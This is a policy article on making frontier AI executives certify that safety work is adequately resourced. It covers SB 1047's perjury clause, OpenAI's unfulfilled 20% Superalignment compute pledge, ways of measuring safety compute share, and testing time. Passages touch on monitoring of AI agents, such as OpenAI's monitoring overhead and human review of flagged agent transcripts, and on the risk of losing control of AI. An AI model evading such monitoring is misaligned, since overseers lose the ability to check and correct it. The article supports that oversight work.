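# Executive certification that safety work is adequately resourced at frontier AI developers

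## What an executive would certify and why a signature might matter

Executive certification of safety resourcing is a proposed rule for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Named leaders of each company would sign a formal statement, for example once a year, that the company gives safety work enough people, computing power, money and time. If the statement were false, both the signer and the company would answer for it. No known frontier AI law contains this duty. The best-known model is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. It is unclear whether a similar signature would move staff and computing power into safety work or mostly produce paperwork.

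### The companies and the work

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers define the category differently, using revenue, spending or compute, which is the processing power used to train, test and run models. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a proposal to the US Congress in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

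Much of the safety work at these companies consists of evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards hold. Most developers also publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists features these frameworks tend to share, including timetables for evaluations, an intention to test hard enough that the results do not understate a model's abilities, and conditions under which the company would halt deployment or development. Thorough testing takes skilled people, weeks of calendar time, and chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. A company can publish a good framework and still not assign enough people or time to carry it out.

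California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise, while giving public bodies the power to check. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no law or current proposal requires those practices to be adequate to the risks. Such a requirement would still depend on resourcing, since even adequate practices fail if companies don't fund them.

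### The parts of a certification

Any certification has five parts, and a drafter has to settle each of them.

1. Who signs. The signatory could be the chief executive, the head of safety, the finance chief, the board, or several of them together. The choice matters because the person who knows the state of the safety work is often not the person who controls the budget.
2. What the signatory certifies. "Safety resources" could mean headcount, compute, evaluation budgets, the time allowed for testing before a release, or all of these, for the whole company or for one model.
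3. The adequacy standard, meaning the test that decides whether resources are enough. It could be a number, such as a minimum share of compute. It could be tied to the company's own framework (did every promised evaluation run in full and on time?), or it could be a judgement about what a careful developer would spend.
4. The evidence behind the statement: budgets, compute logs, staffing records, the requests the safety team made and the answers it got, and supporting certifications, which are signed statements from subordinates on which the signatory relies.
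5. The penalty for a false statement, who can impose it, and what they must prove about the signatory's state of mind.

The adequacy standard is the hardest of these. An accountant can check a finance chief's certification of revenue against invoices and accounting rules. There are no comparable rules for how much safety work is enough, and without some standard, "adequate" is an opinion that is very hard to prove false.

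A recent accord has prominent signatories but lacks several other parts of a certification. On 29 September 2026, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a two-page accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) also describes a principle that companies should sufficiently empower the staff who oversee their models, which is close to a commitment on resourcing. But the reported terms contain no test of what "sufficiently" means, and the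 White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

The accord is also a promise about future conduct, whereas a certification is a statement of present or past fact and so, unlike a promise, can be false on the day someone signs it. A well-resourced company could break a promise about outcomes, such as that no model will cause a catastrophe, through bad luck, and a careless company could keep it through good luck. A resourcing certification covers inputs, which executives control directly, but spending money on safety may not make models any safer.

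Certification overlaps with disclosure, independent audit and the naming of a responsible officer, and a law could combine them. Under a disclosure rule, a company might publish its number of safety staff and leave readers to decide whether that is enough, whereas a certification rule requires an executive to say whether it is. An independent audit gives that judgement to an outside body with access to the company's records. Certification leaves it with an insider who knows more but has more reason to judge favourably, which is why the two are often paired. A named responsible officer has a continuing duty but may never sign a statement about how it was carried out.

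Certification can also cover compliance rather than resources. Anthropic has proposed that covered companies certify compliance with their own safety frameworks and disclose this on a public website. A company could truthfully sign that statement with an undemanding framework and a small safety budget, and a company with a generous budget could still violate its framework.

### How a signature could change conduct

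The most practical argument for requiring a signature is that it gets information to the person who signs. A chief executive who has to sign in March will, if sensible, ask in January what the safety team requested, what it received, and which evaluations it shortened or dropped. Team heads will answer in writing because the chief executive wants protection. Bad news that would otherwise have stopped two levels down then reaches the chief executive, who can no longer plausibly claim not to have known.

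A 2026 case suggests how certification could help and where it might fall short. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that these concerns went unheeded. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack. Company emails reportedly show executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. A certification process would have given the staff a formal channel for their concerns. If the emails are as described, though, some executives already knew about the pace of testing because they had set it, so more information would not have helped much and the signature would have had to work in some other way.

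The most obvious reason a signature might matter is that it exposes the executive to personal legal risk. When a regulator fines a large company, shareholders bear most of the cost, and the executive who cut the testing schedule may lose nothing. If that executive had signed a false certification, a law could punish them personally with a fine, a ban from office or, for deliberate lies, prison. Executives who have little to fear from a corporate fine may take those penalties more seriously.

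A signature could also give the head of safety bargaining power over budgets. Normally, the head of safety competes for funding with many other teams, including product teams that can point to revenue. If the chief executive needs the head of safety's supporting certification before signing, a refusal would cause problems for the chief executive, and both of them know this when they set the budget months earlier. The requirement could therefore affect the budget even if nobody refuses to sign. This works only if the head of safety can refuse and keep the job, and the chief executive can't get the same signature from someone more agreeable.

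The last argument is psychological: signing reminds people of a duty, and people behave better when they have their duty in mind. This effect doesn't depend on inspectors or courts, so it appeals to anyone drafting a rule that costs little to enforce.

### How it could turn into paperwork

The general objection to such duties is that they encourage box-ticking, where a company produces the required documents and signatures without changing its conduct. A compliance team might draw up a checklist, each manager might confirm that resources are adequate because last year's manager did, and the chief executive might then sign the final document. Filling in the forms may even take safety staff away from their other work.

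Careful legal wording also weakens the certification. Lawyers will want the signatory to say that, to the best of their knowledge and in all material respects, resources were reasonable in light of the company's circumstances. Each qualification is defensible, since nobody should go to prison for an honest misjudgement, but together they can make the statement impossible for a prosecutor to prove false.

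Certification can also shift blame downward. Supporting certifications from staff give the chief executive information, but they also let the chief executive say after a failure, perhaps truthfully, that a team leader misled everyone. A penalty that applies only to what the signatory actually knew makes this worse, because it rewards executives for not asking. Whether supporting certifications mainly inform the chief executive or mainly shield that executive from blame seems to depend largely on whether the law also requires the signatory to make inquiries.

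### When a false signature pays

Simple arithmetic shows how much the threat of a penalty can do. Let b be what the signatory personally gains by signing falsely instead of taking the best honest course. Let p be the chance that someone proves the statement false and makes the penalty stick, and L the signatory's personal loss if that happens. For a person who weighs only expected gains and losses, a false signature pays when

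b > p × L.

Suppose a false signature keeps a release on schedule and protects a $2 million bonus (b). The chance of proof (p) is 2%, and the loss if it is proved (L) is $10 million in fines, forfeited pay and future earnings. The expected loss is 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000, a tenth of the gain, so signing falsely pays. The expected loss exceeds the gain only when p exceeds b / L = 2/10, or 20%. If p stayed at 2%, L would have to exceed $100 million to deter the same person.

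These figures are invented, but they illustrate why audits alone might not make proof likely enough. Suppose there is a 25% chance that anyone examines the claim, a 40% chance that the examiner then finds the shortfall, and a 20% chance of then proving that the signatory knew of it. The chance of proof, p, is the product of these, which is the 2% in the example. If a law made examination certain, p would rise only to 8%. To reach 20%, the law would also have to raise the chance of proving knowledge from 20% to 50%, through a clearer adequacy standard or better records of what the signatory was told.

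The deterrent also depends on how much of the loss the executive bears. If the company or its insurer covered $8 million of the $10 million, the executive would lose only $2 million, and a false signature would remain profitable unless p reached 100%.

It is easier to reduce b, the executive's gain from lying. That gain is large when an executive with a shortfall must either sign an unqualified certification or miss a release. The law could also allow a qualified certification, in which the signatory admits the shortfall and says how and when the company will fix it. If the admission leads only to an awkward board meeting, which the signatory would value avoiding at perhaps $150,000, then b falls to $150,000 and even the original expected loss of $200,000 is enough to deter lying. However, the admission adds no safety staff until someone acts on it.

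The condition does not cover an executive who sincerely believes that a small safety team is enough. That executive would sign honestly whatever the values of p and L. This may be the more common case at companies whose leaders are confident in their own models, and only the information argument and the head of safety's bargaining power make much difference to it.

### Do signatures remind people to be honest?

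Psychologists have tested the reminder argument, and the results should worry anyone who relies on it. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) proposed moving the signature from the bottom of a form to the top, so that people would think about honesty before they had a chance to cheat. In two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people did a paid task and then reported their earnings and travel expenses on a tax-style form, while the researchers knew their true scores. Those who signed at the top overstated their performance less, by about 1.05 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.53 in the other. A field study of 13,488 car insurance customers, who reported their odometer readings, showed a smaller effect of 0.20 in the same direction. Governments put time and effort into applying the idea.

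Later experiments did not reproduce the original result. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which all five of the original researchers co-wrote, reports six new studies with 5,794 participants. Five used dice rolls or word puzzles. The sixth, with 1,235 people, directly repeated the first laboratory experiment and had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.10 standard deviations. Across the six studies, the estimated effects on the amount people reported ranged from −0.05 to +0.11, and none was distinguishable from zero. The team also re-examined the insurance data and found that, before anyone signed, average odometer readings were about 75,000 miles in one group and 59,700 in the other, a gap that random assignment should almost never produce in so large a sample.

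A more serious problem emerged in August 2021, when Data Colada, a blog where three behavioural scientists scrutinise published research, posted *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty*. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quoted one of the original authors as "completely convinced" that the field data were fraudulent. He and two co-authors had asked the journal in July to retract the paper, which it did that year. Two years later, Data Colada's *Clusterfake* alleged tampering in the first laboratory experiment too. In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino rejects both that allegation and a Harvard report that reached much the same conclusion about her work.

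These results do not show that signatures are useless. The experiments compared a signature at the top of a form with one at the bottom, and Kristal and colleagues explicitly make no claim about signing versus not signing. They mention two comparisons between signing at the bottom and not signing, neither of which found a difference, but one comes from the discredited 2012 paper and the other is a single dice-rolling study. Some laboratory studies have found less cheating when people make an honesty pledge in advance than when they make no pledge. But the stakes in the replications were $50 or less, and in most of them participants faced no punishment for lying, so the conditions were very different from those of a chief executive signing a legal document with counsel present.

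The signature would also come too late. In theory, a signature works by coming before the temptation, but an executive who certifies last year's resources signs after the company has allocated the compute and shortened the tests. Even if the original finding had been sound, it would have favoured a signature at the start of the budget round. On present evidence, a drafter should give the reminder effect no weight. The drafter should expect any benefit from certification to depend on what the signatory has to find out, what the head of safety can refuse, and how likely a false statement is to be proved.

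## What developers spend on safety and how it can be measured

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known public promise about safety resources dates from July 2023, when OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to superintelligence alignment (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

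The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had been losing out to products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team's compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In August 2024 Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the company.

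It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge, because the wording allows such different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its compute then tripled every year. Its spending on compute has grown at roughly that rate, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Over four years it would have 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. If the pledge meant a fifth of the 2023 chips, running for all four years, safety would get 20 units a year, or 80 in total. That is 2% of the four-year total, and the final year's 20 units would be less than 1% of that year's compute. If it meant a single allotment of 20 units spread over the period, safety would get 0.5% of the total. Altman's later version, a fifth of everything, would come to 800 units, forty times the single allotment.

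Other terms were just as loose. "Secured" might cover only chips already running, or also contracts for chips not yet built. The pledge had no yearly milestones, so OpenAI could have given the team little in 2023 and said it would catch up before July 2027. It was also unclear who the compute was for. The announcement introduced the pledge together with one team but named a research problem as the purpose, and Altman later extended it to all safety work. That could include the routine filtering of harmful answers, which the Superalignment team did not do. OpenAI published no breakdown of its compute with either version, so reporters had to rely on anonymous staff. An executive asked to certify compliance in 2024 could probably have found a reading of the pledge that made the statement true.

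### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported since

More recent figures are more clearly defined. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers measure and publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how each company divides its compute. Anthropic chose the compute measure partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

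Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its AI research and development compute went to safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. The share was about 12% for the research and development that AI led. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company considers these estimates conservative because it did not count work that improves both safety and capability as safety research, and it left out the compute for its safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous use. The same safety research is a smaller share of the company's total compute, which includes the chips that serve customers.

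The method depends on a classifier that sorts workloads into categories. According to Park Jung-hwan's summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), an outsider checking the result would need the category definitions, published alongside the figure, and a fresh run of the classifier on a random sample of the workloads. Anthropic describes the measures as prototypes and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Until they report, the 6% is the company's own estimate for a single week. A large training run that started or finished that week could have changed it a good deal.

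Anthropic adds that safety research generally needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not show the company's total safety effort. This is plausible, but a developer with a low share would also have an incentive to say it. Josh You estimates that the company spent almost $10 billion on chips and related infrastructure in the third quarter. If research and development took between half and three quarters of that, and the July week was typical, safety research cost about $300 million to $450 million in the quarter.

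*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to an August 2026 statement by OpenAI, a new monitoring system for the company's riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers. The match with the 2023 pledge is a coincidence. The new figure applies only to the monitored work, and converting it into a share of all compute would require knowing how much of the company's work the system covers. OpenAI also said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened and attacked its own research systems. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Those decisions gave safety staff time, probably at considerable cost to the company, but they would barely change the measured share of compute spent on safety.

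### One developer, four percentages

The safety compute share is the part of a developer's compute that goes to safety work, as a percentage of a stated total. Much depends on which total, and on what counts as safety work. Take an invented developer with 1,000 units of compute, of which 600 go to research and development and 400 to serving customers. Within the 600, safety research takes 30 units, evaluations take 6, and monitoring takes 60. (A 20% overhead on 300 units of risky work would produce that last number.)

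| What counts as safety work | Total | Safety compute share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research (30) | All compute (1,000) | 3% |
| Safety research (30) | Research and development (600) | 5% |
| Safety research and evaluations (36) | Research and development (600) | 6% |
| Safety research, evaluations and monitoring (96) | Research and development (600) | 16% |

All four percentages are correct, so a chief executive could truthfully certify 16% while a critic cited 3% from the same logs. The 5% definition is probably the closest to Anthropic's, but it isn't clear how Anthropic's classifier categorizes evaluations, and in this example that alone changes the share by one percentage point.

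Another problem with the broad measure is that monitoring grows with the amount of risky work. If the developer expanded that work from 300 units to 400 while keeping its research budget at 600, monitoring would need 80 units and the broad share would rise from 16% to about 19%. The developer would be doing more risky work but no more safety research. If risky work instead stayed at 300 units and engineers halved the resources needed to monitor it, the share would fall to 11%, even if the monitoring were just as effective.

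The narrow measure against all compute is sensitive to sales. If customer demand doubled from 400 units to 800, the 3% would drop to about 2% even if the laboratory's own use of compute stayed the same. A single percentage therefore seems a poor choice for a certification. Separate figures for research, evaluations and monitoring, given in units as well as shares, would be harder to inflate and would let a reader see which had changed.

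### Logging and classifying the work

Any of these figures requires a record of what each chip was doing. The most detailed public proposal for such a record comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants companies to slow it down. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that developers should regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how this would work.

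The company first logs every workload in a database. Each entry records how many hours chips spent on the workload and, depending on the kind of work, details such as who owned it, which chips, model, code and data it used, and which other jobs it started, since agents now launch jobs themselves. The company then converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours, because a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. It also estimates how much of its compute sat idle.

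AI classifiers and people then classify the workloads together. Dean and Larsen count a workload as "capabilities" if it helps to make models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. The rest of the research is "non-capabilities" work. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods, its estimated error rate and short descriptions of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects. It picks these projects at random, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection. An outside auditor checks the whole disclosure.

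*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives an example in which capabilities research and development takes 64% of compute, non-capabilities research and development 4%, safeguard classifiers 4% and idle chips 7%, with most of the rest serving customers. Non-capabilities work is therefore about 6% of research and development compute (4 parts in 68). That figure is not a measure of safety compute, because the category covers any research and development that adds little to capabilities, which could include some narrow product development. An auditor checking a resourcing certification would have to separate safety work from the rest of the category.

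Westover and Sheffield accept that their boundary is fuzzy. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities than let capability work pass as something else, and they don't worry much about activities that use little compute. Labeling doubtful work as capabilities suits a resourcing certification fairly well, because it stops a company from inflating its safety share with ordinary training. But it also gives a developer no credit for research that makes models both safer and more useful, and the developer might do less of that research if the share became a target. Giving little weight to low-compute activities suits a certification badly, because a careful review of whether an evaluation is realistic may use almost no compute and still be among the most valuable safety work a company does.

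Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail if a company were determined to mislead. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error in the accounts to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat. Nobody has run the full system at a frontier developer. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

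Even if the estimate is right, it was meant for checking whether a company has cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 20%, where an error of six percentage points is tolerable. For the developer with 1,000 units, the same error would be 60 units, twice its safety research budget, and an auditor could not use the logs to tell a 3% share from none. If the 6% is instead relative to each category, the 30 units would be uncertain by only about 2. An auditor of safety resources would need to know which kind of error the 6% is, and would probably want to check the small safety categories much more closely than the large ones.

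Dean and Larsen also want these disclosures to carry legal liability, for instance as part of a company's financial reports. They expect this would prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't lying. This is again the information argument for a signature, and it is a prediction about executives' behavior rather than a finding. But it seems stronger when the signatory can check a log than when they have only an impression that resources are adequate.

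### Staff and testing time

There is little public evidence on safety headcount, though it sounds simpler to measure than compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one person's count of a loosely defined group, and it is more than two years old. Company accounts don't help much either. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, but it could not separate staff costs at Anthropic.

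Voluntary surveys can fill some of the gap. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, sends them the same questions for each edition of its index so that readers can compare years. But the survey reproduced in its *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025) lets companies skip questions that would be difficult or inconvenient to answer, so a company with an embarrassing number has good reason to leave it out.

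Another approach is to count what safety staff publish. The forum post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share of the research that developers release and finds a marked downward trend at Anthropic. The post notes that the share of safety work may not have changed, since teams working on products such as Claude Code may have begun to publish more. Publication counts also miss the evaluations and internal reviews that a certification would most need to cover.

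The clearest comparison of testing time comes from a Financial Times report of April 2025. People familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of o3, a model then close to release, had less than a week. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automated tests might cover more in a week than manual tests did in a month in 2023, but some problems only appear after people have spent a long time with a model. The number of calendar days doesn't show whether automation made up for the shorter time, so a useful record would also include how many hours testers worked, whether they had the final version of the model, and which planned tests they dropped.

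AI agents make staff numbers harder to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. They were scored on how much of a performance gap they closed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, whereas two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents cost about $22.50 an hour. The experiment shows that two teams of the same size can now do very different amounts of work if only one uses agents. It doesn't show that agents can replace a safety team, because it tested one task with a clear score and the agents worked roughly ten times as many hours as two people do in an ordinary week.

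Agents can also work for much longer without help than they could a year or two ago. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could handle tasks that take at least 16 hours. 凤凰网 reports that Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. With agents doing more of the work, a developer could halve its safety staff and still truthfully say that it was doing more safety research than before.

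Human judgement about the agents' work may run short instead. At Anthropic, automated monitoring flags around 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people see about 50 of the highest-priority ones. A headcount would not show whether this is a sensible way to filter or leaves too few people looking, so a signatory would do better to ask how much of the agents' work people review and how often the filters miss something serious.

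### How much would be enough?

Even with perfect records of all this, a developer would still need to decide how much safety work was enough. Gan's model illustrates how much the answer depends on assumptions. The model follows one company through a "takeoff period", in which AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator chooses a new split to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator can reduce service to customers only so far, and cannot delay any new capability by more than 12 months.

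Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of progress unchanged. Taking it from research slows progress, and the model gives that pace as

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here K is the company's total compute, x is the share used for capability research, and F is how capable its models already are. The function φ describes how much faster more capable models do research. The exponent ε, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly progress responds to compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, uses the same starting split and explains that when ε is one half, a company must quadruple its research compute to double its rate of progress.

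A company could triple its safety share, from 5% to 15%, by cutting capability research from 50% to 40%. If ε is one half, the pace would fall to √(40/50), or about 89% of its previous level. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, so with this cut it would last about 19.3 months. It would last about 18.8 months if ε were one quarter and about 19.6 if ε were three quarters. The delay therefore ranges from under a month to more than a month and a half, depending on ε, which nobody has measured well.

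However, a delay can also have safety benefits. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger. Slower progress gives that knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also means spending longer with AI models that are already dangerous. If much of the progress on safety would happen without dedicated compute, extra time is worth more and extra safety compute less. In that case, a developer with a low safety compute share and a slow release schedule might be better prepared than one with a high share and a fast schedule.

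Gan's scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff, and the company spends the extra safety compute early, the chance falls to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, the same sacrifice lowers it to 14%. Gan says clearly that these numbers follow from judgements about risk and are not estimates of it. The 5% is also a starting assumption, close to Anthropic's reported 6%, and is not a recommendation based on the model.

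Whether safety compute should come from customers or from capability research also depends on the assumptions. In the baseline, taking it from customers sacrifices less as long as they would receive more than 63.5% of all compute once the takeoff ended. But if the regulator lets customers lose three times as much service, taking it from capability research sacrifices less, however much compute customers could use afterwards. The same is true for a company that devotes a large enough share of its compute to research, and Gan notes that one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. One result is more favorable to proposals for a fixed minimum share. Committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works sacrifices little in the versions Gan tested, unless the safety work also advances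 capabilities.

A signatory can't look up the adequate amount in a model like this, because the model's answer depends on how much risk and lost service people will accept. Compute logs don't contain that judgement either, and they don't record how much the safety team asked for and didn't get. If two developers each put 36 of their 600 research units into safety research and evaluations, their logs would be identical even if one safety team had asked for 36 and the other had asked for 90 and dropped several planned evaluations when it was refused. Fortune's account of the Superalignment team's rejected requests was more informative about this shortfall than any percentage OpenAI could have published. Requests are imperfect evidence too, since a team may ask for more than it needs, or stop asking once it expects to be turned down.

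## Frontier AI law from the perjury clause of 2024 to the rules of 2026

In 2024 California came close to making senior executives of AI companies swear that they had complied with a safety law. The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train. The bill's yearly certification had a named signatory, required contents and a criminal penalty, which is most of what a resourcing certification would need. But it did not mention resources, and the bill never became law. Later European rules mention resources but do not require a signature, and the main US federal bill would require signatures only from outside auditors and verifiers.

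### What the executive would have sworn to

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By July, the bill required each developer to send a yearly "certification under penalty of perjury of compliance with the requirements of this section" to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency, for as long as the model was in commercial or public use. The certification had to be signed by "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". A separate clause required another sworn certification within 30 days of a model's first release but did not specify who had to sign it.

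Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named specific tests. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, and add reasonable safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2028, it would also have needed a yearly independent audit.

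The certification had to describe the harms the model might cause, the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and how the signing officer had verified compliance. The account of verification had to include the materials the officer had reviewed, the testing behind the certification, and contact details for any third parties the company had relied on. This requirement is probably the most useful part of the clause for anyone drafting a similar duty today. It is a matter of judgement whether a protocol gives enough assurance of safety, but a prosecutor could use emails and calendars to check that an executive had read the evaluation reports. The bill set no minimum for this review, however, so an officer who had done very little could have said so truthfully and still signed.

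The clause did not mention staff, compute, money or testing time. Resources mattered only indirectly, because a developer had to implement its protocol as written. If a protocol listed twelve tests and an overstretched team finished nine, an executive who knew this could not truthfully have certified compliance. If the company had instead written a protocol with nine tests because that was all its team could manage, the same executive could probably have signed. The protocol still had to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, but the bill defined that phrase only as not meaning full or practical certainty.

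Another gap in SB 1047 was that the chief executive, who usually has the final say on budgets, could have cut the safety team's funding and left the chief technology officer to sign the certification.

### The argument over perjury

The bill had originally gone further. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March 2024 version required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to certify any such determination under penalty of perjury, before the model existed. A developer that made a mistake in good faith could still comply by reporting the error within 30 days of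 the end of training and ceasing to operate the model, but only if its determination had been reasonable. By July the legislature had dropped the determination and kept the yearly certification.

The bill's opponents in March included the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations. Start-up investors, including Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, later joined them. A common complaint was that the bill could send developers to prison for failing to foresee how people would misuse a model. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not count.

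Wiener was mostly right. In California a person commits perjury by wilfully stating something material that they know to be false, and the maximum sentence is four years in prison. A court cannot convict if the only proof of falsity is one witness who contradicts the defendant, so one former employee's testimony would not have been enough. However, the state's penal code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement they know to be false. An executive who swore without qualification that a model posed no unreasonable risk, with no good basis for thinking so, might therefore have faced prosecution, although honest belief would normally have been a defence.

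In a resourcing certification, this rule would give executives less reason to avoid asking whether safety work is adequately resourced, since signing an unqualified statement without asking would be a legal risk. Lawyers could reduce that risk by qualifying the statement with "to the best of my knowledge", so a drafter who wanted the rule to have this effect would have to prescribe the wording.

A better objection was that the terms were vague. In 2024 nobody had settled what counted as an "unreasonable risk" from an AI model, so two careful companies with the same test results could have reached different conclusions. A prosecutor would have struggled to prove that an executive knew such a judgement was false. The threat of prison might therefore have worried conscientious signatories much more than cynical ones.

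The perjury clause would have put some of the risk on the person who signed the certification, whereas the company would have paid the bill's fines. The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $100 million and $300 million for a model trained with $1 billion of compute. The Frontier Model Division would also have reviewed the certifications every year and published a summary of its findings.

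### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener gave up the perjury clause in August 2024. Calvin describes the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The certification became a "statement of compliance", which developers would send to the state's attorney general. The signer still had to be a chief technology officer or someone more senior. According to Calvin, the bill now created no new criminal liability, and existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply to the statements. A deliberate lie might still have been a crime.

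Other changes in the same amendments may have weakened the signed statement more than removing the perjury penalty did. The attorney general could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. A company would have escaped those penalties for a provably false statement that led to neither. The amendments also eliminated the proposed Frontier Model Division. The attorney general would receive the statements, but Calvin's overview mentions no duty to review them.

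In exchange, developers would have to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports. The state would write binding rules for auditors, and the attorney general could seek civil penalties against auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important. The bill's standard also changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases. This would have made the statement easier to sign honestly, because "reasonable assurance" is closer to a promise about how a model will behave. An executive can know whether the company took the care a reasonable developer would take, and courts have long experience judging such questions.

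Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The perjury clause had been removed six weeks earlier, so the veto is weak evidence about whether a governor would accept an executive certification.

### Europe names the resources

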